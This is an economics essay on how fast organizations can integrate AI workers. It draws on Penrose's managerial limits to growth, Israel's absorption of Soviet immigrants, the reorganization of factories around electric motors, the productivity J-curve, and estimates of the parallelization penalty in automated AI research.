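In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose argues that the supply of experienced managers limits how fast a firm can grow. She had spent the summer of 1954 inside the Hercules Powder Company, a chemicals manufacturer (Langlois, *Edith Penrose*, 2024).

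A firm needs managers who know it and have worked with each other. It can't hire such people from outside, because they get this experience only by working there. It can hire new managers, but the existing ones have to greet, install and teach them, as Mahoney (2009) summarizes Penrose's argument in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959)*. That leaves the existing managers less time to run the firm and plan its expansion. If the firm grows faster than the new managers can gain experience, it becomes less efficient. Brooks saw programmers lose time to training on a single late project, and Penrose argued that a similar loss of time affects the growth of a whole firm.

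The limit applies to each period and changes over time. When managers finish an expansion, they have time for the next one, and newcomers become experienced enough to teach others. Tan and Mahoney (2007) explain in *The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries* that managers also turn recurring problems into routines, which need less of their attention. The resulting spare managerial capacity gives the firm a reason to grow again. Fast growth in one period leads to slower growth in the next, a pattern economists call the Penrose effect.

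One way to write this down is as an adjustment cost that rises more than in proportion to the growth rate. A simple version is

cost = *a* × *N* × *g*²

where *N* is the number of workers at the start of a quarter, *g* is the growth rate in that quarter and *a* is a constant. Suppose the company has 100 workers, and growing by 25% costs it 5% of the quarter's work, or five worker-quarters (so *a* is 0.8). Growing by 50% then costs 20 worker-quarters, and doubling costs 80.

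Growing slowly loses much less work. A company that goes from 100 workers to 195 in three quarterly steps of 25% loses about 19 worker-quarters in total, while one that hires all 95 in the first quarter loses 72. But hiring them all at once also gives the company 109 more worker-quarters of labor by the end of the third quarter, because the newcomers start sooner. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the labor costs. It isn't if the workers' pay uses up nearly everything they produce. If AI workers cost a tenth of what they produce, the extra labor is worth 98 worker-quarters after paying for it, well above the additional 53 lost by hiring faster. So the same adjustment costs would slow a company less when labor is cheap.

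The formula is only an illustration, and it gives absurd results when a company adds very many workers at once. Under the formula, adding 10,000 workers in one quarter would use up 800,000 worker-quarters, but the company could avoid nearly all of that loss by leaving most of the new workers idle.

Data on ordinary hiring show costs that rise in this way. *The costs of hiring skilled workers* (Blatter, Muehlemann and Schenker, 2012) found that Swiss firms spend 10 to 17 weeks' wages on the average skilled hire, depending on the size of the firm, including the cost of settling the person in. An additional hire costs more, up to 24 weeks' wages, when a firm is already hiring many people.

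### Why doing things faster costs more

Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, gave a more general reason for such costs, which they call time compression diseconomies. In their example, a British lord tells an American that a lawn like his needs good soil, good seed, and five centuries of daily watering and weekly mowing.

They argue that when time is held fixed, adding more of every other input brings smaller and smaller gains. An MBA student may not learn as much in one year as in two, even with twice as many teachers and books. In research, spending at a steady rate tends to add more know-how than spending at twice the rate for half as long.

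Dierickx and Cool also distinguish "generic labor," which a firm can rent in the market, from firm-specific skills and knowledge, which it has to build up through work and training. They compare this stock of skills and knowledge to the water in a bathtub, which takes time to rise even though the tap can be opened at once.

Rented AI workers are generic labor in this sense, but a faster AI can do the same amount of studying in less time without skipping any of it. Its speed doesn't help when the knowledge comes from events it can't speed up. For example, to learn how hospitals reassign their nurses during a flu season, it has to wait for one, unless somebody kept good records of the last.

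### If a round of integration takes a week

The length of time it takes to integrate each group of newcomers matters enormously, because growth compounds. Suppose an organization can integrate 25% more workers in each round, and the newcomers then help with the next round. Here is how quickly it grows, and how long it takes to get from 100 workers to 10,100:

| Length of a round | Growth in a year | Time to reach 10,100 workers |
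|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 2.4-fold | 5¼ years |
| 6½ weeks | 6-fold | 2½ years |
| 1 month | 15-fold | 21 months |
| 1 week | 109,000-fold | 21 weeks |

With weekly rounds, the company would have almost 11 million workers after a year, more than the 7 million that Epoch AI thought OpenAI's hardware could run in October 2025. The company would run out of computing power, money or customers long before then, so integration would no longer limit its growth.

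These figures assume that newcomers can integrate other newcomers. If the original 100 people have to integrate every AI worker themselves, at 25 a week, the company reaches only 1,400 workers after a year, and integrating 10,000 would take almost eight years. Explosive growth therefore requires both weekly rounds and AI workers that take over most of the teaching or make it unnecessary.

### Which parts of integration AI can shorten

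Reading is the easiest part of onboarding to shorten, because an AI worker can go through the company's code, manuals and old emails in hours or days. Staff have to train only one AI worker for each kind of job, since the company can then copy it. If 10,000 AI workers fill 200 kinds of job and staff can train 25 AI workers a week, training takes eight weeks.

Unwritten knowledge takes longer to pass on, because often nobody notices that it is missing. A programmer may know that the nurses at one hospital ignore the official shift codes, but never have thought to write it down. AI workers could interview all 100 employees about such things and keep much fuller records of their own work than people do, but they will still discover some gaps only when something goes wrong. Tan and Mahoney argue that established routines are easier to pass on than uncodified knowledge, so a company with well-described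 procedures has a head start.

Trust is harder to speed up. Dierickx and Cool point out that a firm cannot buy its customers' trust and has to earn it through a history of honest dealings. Unlike a newly hired person, an AI copy can rely on the record of other copies. If a scheduling agent has worked at one hospital for a year without serious faults, another hospital has some reason to trust its copies. However, the record is good evidence only for the same model doing similar work, and AI companies replace their models every few months. A flaw in one copy is probably in all the others too, so a careful hospital might want more evidence before it uses thousands of them.

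Access rights and liability depend partly on other organizations. A hospital's security staff have to decide which records the AI workers may read, and lawyers and insurers have to settle who pays if a faulty roster leaves a ward without nurses. They may need to do this only once for each hospital or type of work, so the wait need not grow with the number of AI workers. But the company cannot shorten the wait by renting more AI workers, except where AI can help the hospital and the insurer make these decisions.

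The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how short a round can get. Suppose reading takes up half of a 13-week round, and learning unwritten practices and waiting for permission take up the other half. If AI cuts the reading time to almost nothing and changes nothing else, the round still lasts about six and a half weeks. The company would then grow sixfold in a year, which is extremely fast for a firm but far less than weekly rounds would allow.

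### Tests of the Penrose effect

Tan and Mahoney described earlier tests as supportive but not robust. The strength of the effect varied with the kind of firm and how it expanded. In two studies of American firms, those that franchised grew faster than those that opened their own outlets, which take more of managers' time. This fits Penrose's argument, but franchisees also bring their own money, so managers' time may not fully explain the difference.

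Tan and Mahoney followed Japanese firms in the United States. Firms were better able to grow in consecutive periods if they had sent more staff from Japan and had more experience at home before they entered the US market. Both factors make it easier to train local managers, so the finding is evidence that the supply of experienced people matters for growth.

Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues (2026), in *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose’s Theory*, analyzed 144,705 Dutch firms from 2011 to 2019. When a firm's growth through hiring was 10 percentage points higher than usual, its growth the next year was about 4.4 points lower. An earlier study of 11,525 Swedish firms found a drop of only about one point.

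The Dutch figure is probably too high. The method compares each firm with its own average, and a typical firm has only about four years of records. One year of exceptional growth raises that average, so the other years look low even if that year had no effect on them. If growth were random, a simple version of this method with four years per firm would still show a drop of 2.5 points. Growth may also actually slow because a firm that hired everyone it needed for a large contract has no reason to hire again the next year, even if its managers have time to spare.

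Even if the Penrose effect accounted for all 4.4 points, the firm would keep more than half of its extra growth, so this is evidence of a slowdown, not of a limit on growth. The evidence also comes from firms growing much more slowly than early AGI labor would make possible. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues classify a firm as high-growth if it averages at least 20% a year for three years, while a company of 100 that takes in 10,000 workers grows by 10,000%.

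Buying another company is a closer comparison, because many workers arrive at once and are already organized. In the Dutch data, firms that had made acquisitions hired slightly less in the following year, then slightly more two to four years later. Any benefit to profit growth appeared only in the fourth year. The gains seem to have been delayed while the two companies learned to work together. The Swedish study found an immediate benefit, perhaps because its firms were larger and older and so better at absorbing the companies they bought. A team of AI agents that arrives with its own planners and records might be easier to absorb than 10,000 separate workers.

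### The Soviet migration to Israel

Whole economies sometimes take in many skilled workers quickly too. When the Soviet Union let its citizens leave in 1989, many Jews moved to Israel, which gave them citizenship on arrival. According to Cohen and Hsieh's *Macroeconomic and Labor Market Impact of Russian Immigration in Israel* (2000), more than 710,000 had come by 1997, increasing Israel's working-age population by 15%. Economists value this episode because Israel's economy did not cause it. As *The Impact of Mass Migration on the Israeli Labor Market* (1997) explains, people left because an unstable Soviet Union had lifted its restrictions on emigration, and they chose Israel partly because other countries were harder to enter.

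At the height of the influx, in 1990 and 1991, the wages of Israelis already in the country fell and the return to capital rose. The higher return led to an investment boom, and by 1997 both wages and the return to capital were back at their earlier levels. Cohen and Hsieh argue that a standard model of economic growth explains all of this.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose output is

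*Y* = *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3)

where *K* is capital and *L* is labor. If labor grows by 15% and capital does not grow, output rises by just under 10%, wages fall by 4.6% and the return to capital rises by just under 10%. Investors respond by building more offices and factories. Once capital has also grown by 15%, output is up 15%, and wages and the return to capital are back where they started. The gain was partly delayed, and the reason was a shortage of equipment. No coordination overhead is involved.

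In the same formula, ten times as much labor with the same capital yields only 4.6 times as much output. Returns to AGI labor could therefore fall steeply in its first years even with perfect coordination.

Simulations in *The macroeconomic effects of immigration* suggest that without the immigrants, Israel would have had considerably lower output, consumption and investment, but also higher real wages and lower unemployment. In *A Macroeconomic Experiment in Mass Immigration*, Hercowitz and Yashiv (2002) found that employment among native Israelis fell about a year after immigrants arrived. They attribute the lag to the immigrants' spending, which raised the demand for labor before the immigrants started to compete for jobs.

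It also seems to have taken time to put the immigrants' skills to use. According to the economics site VoxEU, highly skilled immigrants' wages grew by 8% a year for ten years, more than doubling. Part of the increase came from changing occupations and gaining experience in Israel, and part from a general rise in what skills paid. *Israel's Immigration Story* still describes the immigrants' integration into the labor market as quick, and credits them with raising productivity. Both can be true because an engineer who takes the first available job may find work quickly but take years to return to engineering.

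The Israeli case shows that an economy can absorb a large group of skilled workers within several years, but it differs from the arrival of early AGI labor in several important ways:

- The increase was 15% over about eight years. AI labor could grow many times faster, and much of it could go to a few companies instead of being spread over thousands of employers.
- Immigrants needed homes and bought food, furniture and clothes, so they created demand as well as labor. AI workers mainly create demand for chips, data centers and electricity.
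- Many immigrants had to learn Hebrew, and the government helped. Cohen Goldner, Eckstein and Weiss, in *The Immigration from the Former Soviet Union to Israel*, list language courses, vocational training and housing subsidies among their benefits. AI workers need none of these.
- Immigrants could sign contracts, take legal responsibility for their work and start companies. AI workers need a person or company to do this for them.
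- Israel financed most of its investment boom by borrowing from abroad, as VoxEU notes. The world as a whole cannot do that if every country wants to build data centers at once.

Some of these differences would make AI labor easier to absorb and others would make it harder, so Israel's experience alone is not enough reason to expect absorption to take seven years.

### Why small measured gains can have other causes

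Figures on which companies use AI are hard to interpret. Cohen and Levinthal's theory would predict that companies with related knowledge, such as software firms, adopt AI first. But those companies also have more of the work that AI does best, so their early adoption would not show that prior knowledge caused it.

AI could have little measured effect on profits for many reasons other than companies struggling to absorb it. A survey that counts only how many companies report an effect would show no change even if the effect at each of them doubled. Profit is also a poor measure of output. If every supplier of hospital software uses AI to halve its costs and competition forces them to cut prices, hospitals gain and the suppliers' profits may not change. Some companies may not use AI because of privacy rules, or because it cannot yet do much of their work. Measured productivity can also dip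 while firms spend time and money reorganizing, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

Research can be misread in a similar way. If AI speeds up forming hypotheses more than testing them, testing becomes the bottleneck and untested hypotheses accumulate.

Research can become much faster even as the backlog of untested hypotheses grows. Suppose a laboratory generates 12 hypotheses a month and tests 10. With AI, it generates 25 and tests 15. The backlog grows by ten a month instead of two, but the laboratory tests 50% more hypotheses. The scientists can also choose the most promising hypotheses from a longer list.

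To find out how much coordination limits AI labor, researchers would need to know what AI workers are waiting for. Coordination overhead is the cause if agents sit idle because nobody has given them access to records or decided what they should do, but not if they are waiting for a trial on a hospital ward to finish. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using surveys of how many people use AI. They would learn more by comparing companies that use the same model for similar work, especially if some had reorganized and others had not.

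## Which changes in management AI workers need, and how fast they come

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a trial with 515 fast-growing startups. All of them received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had reorganized their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general business practice. The startups that studied these cases found 44% more uses for AI, mainly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high, though they wanted 39.5% less outside investment and no more workers than the other group.

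Access to AI cannot explain the difference, because both groups had it. But a typical startup may have gained much less than the average, since the largest gains went to the top tenth. Suppose nine out of ten startups in each group earn $1,000. If the tenth earns $11,000 in one group and $29,000 in the other, average revenue is 1.9 times as high in the second group. It is also easier to double a small revenue than a large one. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one startup that went from nothing to $40,000 and four paying customers during the ten-week program.

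### Why changing one thing at a time can fail

A complementary management innovation is a new way of organizing work without which a new technology yields little of its potential. Each is worth more when the other is in place, and adopting only one can lower output.

Suppose the hospital-software company completes 100 features a year, and its department heads approve each one at a monthly meeting. It could instead write a precise specification and automatic tests for every feature, and release whatever passes. These are the features it would complete in a year:

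| | Monthly approval meeting | Specifications and automatic tests |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 100 | 80 |
| People and AI workers | 90 | 400 |

Without AI workers, the new procedure's specifications and tests take up a fifth of everyone's time. If the company adds AI workers but keeps the old meeting, the department heads lose time sorting through far more proposals than they can approve. Adding AI workers therefore reduces the company's output by 10 features under the old procedure and increases it by 320 under the new one.

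If two changes raise output only when made together, a careful manager who tries each one alone for a few months will see output fall both times and reject both. Real reorganizations are even harder because they involve more than two changes, and just ten yes-or-no choices can be combined in 1,024 ways.

Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), in *Beyond Computation*, describe a manufacturer of medical products that they call MacroMed. The company bought computer-controlled machines to offer more variety, stopped paying workers by the piece, and let them schedule the machines. At first the results fell well short of management's hopes. The workers had learned never to stop a machine to change products, and they kept to that rule, which wasted the new machines' flexibility and left piles of half-finished goods. They were not trying to undermine the change. The new machines were so flexible that workers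 could run them much like the old ones.

MacroMed eventually put the equipment in a new plant, with young employees who knew little about the old practices. Productivity rose so much that management had the factory windows painted black to stop competitors from looking in.

AI workers are more flexible than any machine, so a company could fit them into its existing jobs, meetings and reporting lines as if they were new employees, without necessarily losing any output. However, the company might be satisfied with a small gain and never discover the large one it could get from reorganizing.

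### Which changes went with computers, and which may go with AI

In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) used data on American firms and found that computers, reorganized workplaces and new products or services reinforced each other's effect on productivity. The 1999 working paper describes the reorganized workplaces as having broader jobs for ordinary workers, more decisions made at lower levels and more self-managing teams. These changes were not randomly assigned, so part of the pattern may exist because well-run firms are good at choosing both technology and organization.

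There is less evidence about AI workers, but it points to some specific changes. One is to write procedures down. In OpenAI's Codex, a "skill" is a stored set of instructions for a recurring job, which colleagues can share. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that the share of weekly users who used a skill rose from 5.4% at the start of March 2026 to 26.6% by June 11. Among OpenAI's own staff it was 96.2%. Some skills come with the product, but others contain a team's own rules, which someone on the team has to write.

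Another change is to reorder the work. Johnston and colleagues cite research by Demirer and colleagues, who found that AI raises productivity most when it can carry out an unbroken chain of steps. Suppose preparing a roster takes eight steps, and people do the second, fourth and sixth while AI does the rest. The work then changes hands six times. If the company can move the three human steps to the end, the work changes hands once.

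Pay may have to change too. In August 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba ran an experiment with 647 customer service workers, some of whom began supervising chats that AI handled. Alibaba paid these workers for each chat, whether or not the AI handled it, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026). If it had paid only for chats that people handled, they would have earned less by letting the AI handle chats.

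### Electric motors and railways

Electrification is the best-known example of a long wait for reorganization. The economic historian Paul David made it famous in 1990 by comparing the electric generator with the computer. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Factories replaced this system with separate electric motors for individual machines between 1880 and 1930, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983).

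For much of that time, factories used a halfway arrangement called group drive. Each electric motor turned a shaft that powered several machines, so factory layouts changed little. The large gains came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. Factories could now be single-story buildings, with machines placed in the order the work required. Materials moved through them faster, and a change in one department no longer stopped the whole plant.

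*General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that American manufacturing output, relative to the labor and capital used, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Over the same decade, electricity's share of the power used in manufacturing rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%.

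David and Wright attribute much of the 40-year delay in reorganizing factories around electricity to old plants that still worked and were not worth replacing. Electricity from power companies also became much cheaper only after about 1914. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and industrial labor became 50% to 70% more expensive relative to other prices, which gave employers a strong reason to use it better. These causes came together in the 1920s, so we can't tell how long managers would have needed just to work out how to reorganize a factory.

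American railways developed a new form of management much faster. In *The Visible Hand* (1977), the historian Alfred Chandler traces layered management largely to them. After two trains collided head-on in Massachusetts in October 1841, the Western Railroad within months drew up a formal structure with regional divisions and clear responsibilities. In the 1850s Daniel McCallum extended the idea on the Erie Railroad, which was nearly 500 miles long and too big for one superintendent to oversee in person. Large industrial companies built similar hierarchies later in the century.

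Managers can't ignore bad organization when it causes a collision, but a factory with a poor layout can keep running while earning less than it could. Similarly, companies may reorganize quickly after AI workers cause an obvious disaster, such as leaving a hospital ward without nurses, and slowly if the only harm is that some features never get built.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganizing takes work, and official statistics mostly don't count what that work produces. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson use this to explain the productivity J-curve. If 20 of the hospital-software company's 100 employees spend a year writing specifications and tests, the company completes 80 features instead of 100. Its measured productivity falls by 20%, even though the specifications and tests are valuable. The next year, all 100 employees return to making features and complete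 130. Measured productivity is now 30% above its original level, because the statistics don't count the specifications and tests as capital. On a graph, the fall and the larger rise look like a J.

This hidden investment may be large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt judged that counting it could multiply the capital associated with computers by five or more.

Lower productivity during a reorganization can also be a real loss rather than a measurement error. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, tested this with 2017 and 2021 US Census Bureau data on factories. About 23% of factories used some AI by 2021, such as machine vision for quality control. Factories that were one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use were 1.33% less productive than otherwise similar factories.

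A second method estimated a productivity loss of 44%. It compared plants whose managers reported a lack of AI expertise as a barrier to using AI with plants whose managers did not, and assumed that this barrier affects productivity only through the use of AI. But some managers may not report a lack of expertise because they know too little to notice it. If those managers also run their plants badly, the estimate includes losses caused by bad management rather than AI. Even if the assumption holds, the estimate applies only to plants whose use of AI depended on this barrier. McElheran and colleagues don't expect such losses at digitally advanced firms.

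Plants that used more AI showed signs of disruption. They kept more half-finished goods in stock, bought more robots and cut staff. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss was associated with giving up management practices that had worked well.

Growth came later, at least for firms that survived the dip. Among younger plants, a one standard deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labor productivity from 2017 to 2021. These figures leave out firms that failed during the dip, which makes the later gains look better. The data also don't show when each plant adopted AI, so they can't be used to measure how long the dip lasted.

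These factories used AI from before ChatGPT to run physical production, so they are a poor guide to a software company. But something similar happened in customer service at Alibaba. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that an AI assistant helped the weakest workers most, while the quality of the best workers' service fell. With the AI, the best workers took longer to respond, and more customers contacted support again right away. Perhaps the best workers, like the older factories, already had good routines that the AI disrupted.

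The US economy as a whole may already be on the rising part of the curve. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the view that a "harvest phase" was starting after productivity growth doubled in 2025. One good year is weak evidence, because productivity growth also varies with the business cycle.

Early AGI labor could make the dip much smaller. In the example, output falls because 20 people stop making features. If AI workers write the specifications and tests, and people only answer questions and approve the results, the job might take only two people's time. The company would then lose 2% of its output for a year instead of 20%.

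### What better management did for Indian textile plants

Those are guesses about AI, but one randomized trial measured how much and how quickly firms can gain from better management. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports the trial, which gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms. An earlier summary with the same title (Bloom, 2011) describes 20 firms with about 300 employees each. Consultants first diagnosed the problems at every plant, then spent four months helping the treatment plants fix them.

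Productivity at those plants rose by 17% in the first year. Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of this kind, reports that in the short run quality defects fell by about a third, inventory fell by about a sixth, and output rose by 9.4%. Annual profits rose by about $325,000. The consulting cost $75,000 per plant at a discounted rate, so it paid for itself in about three months. Even at the full price of roughly $250,000, it would have done so within a year. Within three years, the firms that had received help also opened more plants.

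Bloom and colleagues found that profit-seeking owners had not already made these changes mainly because they lacked information. But plants that received only a diagnosis of their problems typically did not adopt the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings and clearly defined roles. They also needed someone to help them put the advice into practice.

Competition had not solved the problem either. A well-managed firm could in principle have expanded until the badly managed ones closed, but limits on managers' time seem to have prevented this. This is consistent with Penrose's argument that the supply of experienced managers limits a firm's growth.

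The trial involved few firms. The consultants already knew which practices worked, so a year is a reasonable estimate of how long it takes to copy good management. Inventing good ways to manage AI workers may take much longer, since no consultant has yet seen a well-run company with 100 people and 10,000 AI workers.

### Whether reorganizing around AI will be faster

The wait will probably be much shorter than it was for electric motors. The hospital-software company can change its procedures without putting up a new building. AI workers can help design and carry out the new procedures. And if established companies are too slow, new ones can start without old habits.

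Not needing new buildings clearly helps companies change faster. Alibaba's trial with supervised chats lasted 17 days, and the company began giving the system to all its workers the next day. A factory owner in 1910 could not have replaced a plant that quickly. However, old habits hindered MacroMed even though it already had its new machines. Software companies also have old habits, along with old code and contracts that still work well enough to keep.

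People also adopt tools faster than they reorganize. In a field experiment by Dillon and colleagues, cited by Johnston and colleagues, workers given an AI tool for email, meetings and writing saved time but showed little sign of changing the number or mix of their tasks. Codex was available to many organizations in June 2026, but only 17.3% of the business users in OpenAI's data had used it in the previous 28 days, compared with almost everyone at OpenAI. OpenAI's staff have unlimited use of it and know the models unusually well, so other companies may not catch up just by waiting. Use was uneven even at OpenAI, where the median employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours a day and the top 1% of employees had at least about 71 hours of agent work a day.

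Some companies did part of the reorganization years ago. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) found that firms with more remote hiring in 2021 and 2022 later mentioned generative AI more often in their job advertisements. It argues that remote work had already led these firms to invest in technology that AI can use. The link was stronger at firms that ordered staff back to the office, which suggests that they may also have used AI to replace work that went badly remotely. Job advertisements show how firms plan to use AI but don't measure the results.

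Whether AI can design the reorganization is less certain. The Indian firms lacked information and help with following it, and an early AGI worker could supply both to every company at once, for much less than $250,000. But AI advice has a mixed record. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* did not establish an average benefit for Kenyan business owners given an assistant based on GPT-4, a 2023 model. The startup trial also gives reason for doubt, because startups in the comparison group could have asked their AI models how to reorganize but still found fewer uses for AI than those that had seen real cases.

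Today's models would probably give better advice, and AGI-level workers could also run the daily quality meeting, keep the records and notice when people went back to the old way. They could test many procedures at the same time on different products, but they would still have to wait for results when a procedure's faults take months to appear.

### How fast new firms could take over

New firms avoid the disruption of giving up old routines. Younger factories had smaller losses from AI than older ones, and MacroMed succeeded only when it started again at a new plant. Small startups in the trial found profitable uses for AI within weeks. None of this shows how quickly new firms win customers from established ones.

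In the past, new firms have taken over slowly. The economists John Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda found that American firms in their first year typically employ about 3% of private-sector workers. If each year's new firms kept that share, it would take about 17 years of new firms to account for half of all employment. AI-based companies could take over faster, because they can grow without hiring and their share of output could far exceed their share of jobs.

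Suppose hospitals spend $100 million a year on scheduling software, and a new supplier starts with sales of $40,000. To win a tenth of the market, it has to grow 250-fold. That takes about two years if sales double every quarter, and eight if they double every year. AI workers could write the software and support thousands of customers, but a hospital with a three-year contract may not switch until the contract ends.

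A shortage of managers protected badly run textile firms in India, and AI could remove that shortage. AI could also help established companies, which already have customers and data and can spread the cost of a new system over more sales. They can start a separate unit, as MacroMed did. McElheran and colleagues estimate that factories not using AI were 40% more productive per worker if other plants in the same firm used it. This estimate calls for the same caution as the 44% loss because the methods are similar.

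Both new and old companies may have to reorganize repeatedly. Electric motors changed slowly enough that a factory could reorganize around them once, but AI companies release new models every few months. Having people check every change makes sense with one model and wastes time with the next. Suppose a company's organization is always a year behind. If the output that AI makes possible doubles every year, the company produces half of what it could. If the possible output grows tenfold every year, the company produces only a tenth. In both cases, the constant lag lowers the company's output but not its growth rate.

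## Whether many AI researchers speed up research in proportion

AI workers are starting to do the research that determines how soon new AI models arrive and how much each one can do. A laboratory that can run a thousand times as many researchers might progress a thousand times as fast, or only a few times as fast. The difference could grow very large over time, because better AI would in turn supply more researchers.

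Adding researchers increases output less reliably than adding factory workers. A furniture company that doubles its workforce, machines and buildings can double its output by making more of the same chairs, but a second research team adds nothing if it only finds the same idea as the first. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that two copies of a blueprint are no more valuable than one. More researchers therefore speed up progress only if they can do different useful work at the same time and then combine the results.

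### The standard equation

Economists usually describe research with an equation like this one:

growth rate of *A* = *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology. In AI research it can stand for the efficiency of algorithms, so that doubling *A* lets the same chips run twice as many AI workers. *L* is the number of researchers. (The equation omits a constant that sets the units.)

The exponent λ is the parallelization penalty. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they make progress less than twice as fast because some of them duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and technology has become four times better, the same number of researchers improve it at half the rate.

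Now suppose AI does all the research and the laboratory gets no new chips. Each doubling of *A* then doubles the number of researchers, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*, and we can replace one with the other:

growth rate of *A* = *A*^λ × *A*^(−β) = *A*^(λ−β)

Forecasters usually compare λ and β using the ratio *r* = λ/β. As technology improves, growth speeds up if *r* is above 1, continues at a constant exponential rate if *r* is 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1. Forecasters call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion because better software drives it without additional hardware.

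An explosion is possible even if λ is low. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, *r* is 2. Most of the added research effort is wasted, but progress still accelerates because ideas get harder to find very slowly. The penalty makes the acceleration more gradual. Each doubling of *A* raises the growth rate by 7% with these values, compared with 32% if λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4, which also gives an *r* of 2.

### Estimates of *r*

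When technology grows at a steady rate, the growing number of researchers exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. *r* then equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. If research effort doubles once a year and algorithmic efficiency doubles one and a half times a year, *r* is 1.5.

This method cannot measure λ, because a value of 0.2 fits a steady history as well as 0.8 does if β changes in proportion. Tadepalli makes the same point in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which also collects published estimates of *r*. One is from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which simulates AI research after AI takes it over.

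| Basis of the estimate | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Efficiency of recent AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision, with adjustments (Forethought) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several areas of AI | none | 1–4 |

Most of these ranges include values on both sides of 1, so they don't settle whether progress would accelerate or slow down.

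The basic measurements are uncertain. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort each triple every year, which makes *r* equal to 1. But the estimates of efficiency growth they list include 2.5-fold and tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, 2.5-fold growth gives an *r* of 0.8 and tenfold growth gives 2.1.

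These calculations assume that AI has taken over research completely. For the current mix of people and AI, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point raised research effort by 15%. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff estimated came with a 16-point rise, which is at most about 9% per point, but the gain per point seems to be rising.

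### How large the penalty is

A thousand researchers make progress as fast as one researcher working at 126 times normal speed if λ is 0.7, or at 16 times normal speed if λ is 0.4.

| λ | Speed of 1,000 researchers compared with one | Gain from doubling the number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 15% |
| 0.4 | 16 | 32% |
| 0.6 | 63 | 52% |
| 0.7 | 126 | 62% |
| 0.75 | 178 | 68% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100% |

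All the values below 1 mean diminishing returns, but none of them implies a ceiling. Even at 0.2, a laboratory can always speed up research by adding enough researchers.

The lowest figure, about 0.2, is the average Sequeira and Neves (2020) found by combining many earlier statistical studies in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*. They also found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that journals favor certain results. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research by the number of people doing it, which is the measure that matters here.

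Forecasters of AI progress use higher values. Forethought assumes 0.6, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes 0.75 for technology as a whole. Nobody has measured λ for a laboratory of AI researchers. Gote and colleagues' figures on team size among human programmers imply an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.65, but they measured changes to code, and a large team can produce a lot of code without having a new idea.

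A value near 0.2 seems implausible for a single laboratory. It would mean that 4,000 researchers work only about five times as fast as one, and that a laboratory could dismiss half of them and lose only 13% of its speed. AI companies have been doubling or tripling their staff every year. This hiring is not conclusive evidence against a value near 0.2, because many of the new employees build products rather than do research, and the 15% gain in speed from doubling the number of researchers may be worth a great deal to a company in a close race.

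Another reason for doubt is that the average of 0.2 includes studies of whole countries, where rival companies unknowingly duplicate each other's secret work. A laboratory can prevent some of that duplication among its own staff. Errors in measuring research effort would also tend to push the estimates toward zero. Consistent with this, Sequeira and Neves found higher values in studies that used instrumental variables, a technique that can correct for such errors.

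On the other hand, copies of one AI model may duplicate each other's work more than people do, as Anthropic's game-building test suggested. *Does AI speed up research?* compares the problem to picking apples with a robot that can reach only the low branches. As of March 2026, an AI agent could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of skilled human work, but running it a second time did not produce another week's worth. A better model could find improvements that are harder to reach, but more copies of the same model would mostly find the same ones.

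The penalty may also get worse as the number of researchers grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing population of AI researchers would take on the easily divided tasks first, leaving those that are harder to divide. A constant λ would then underestimate how much the first added researchers speed up research and overestimate how much the last ones do.

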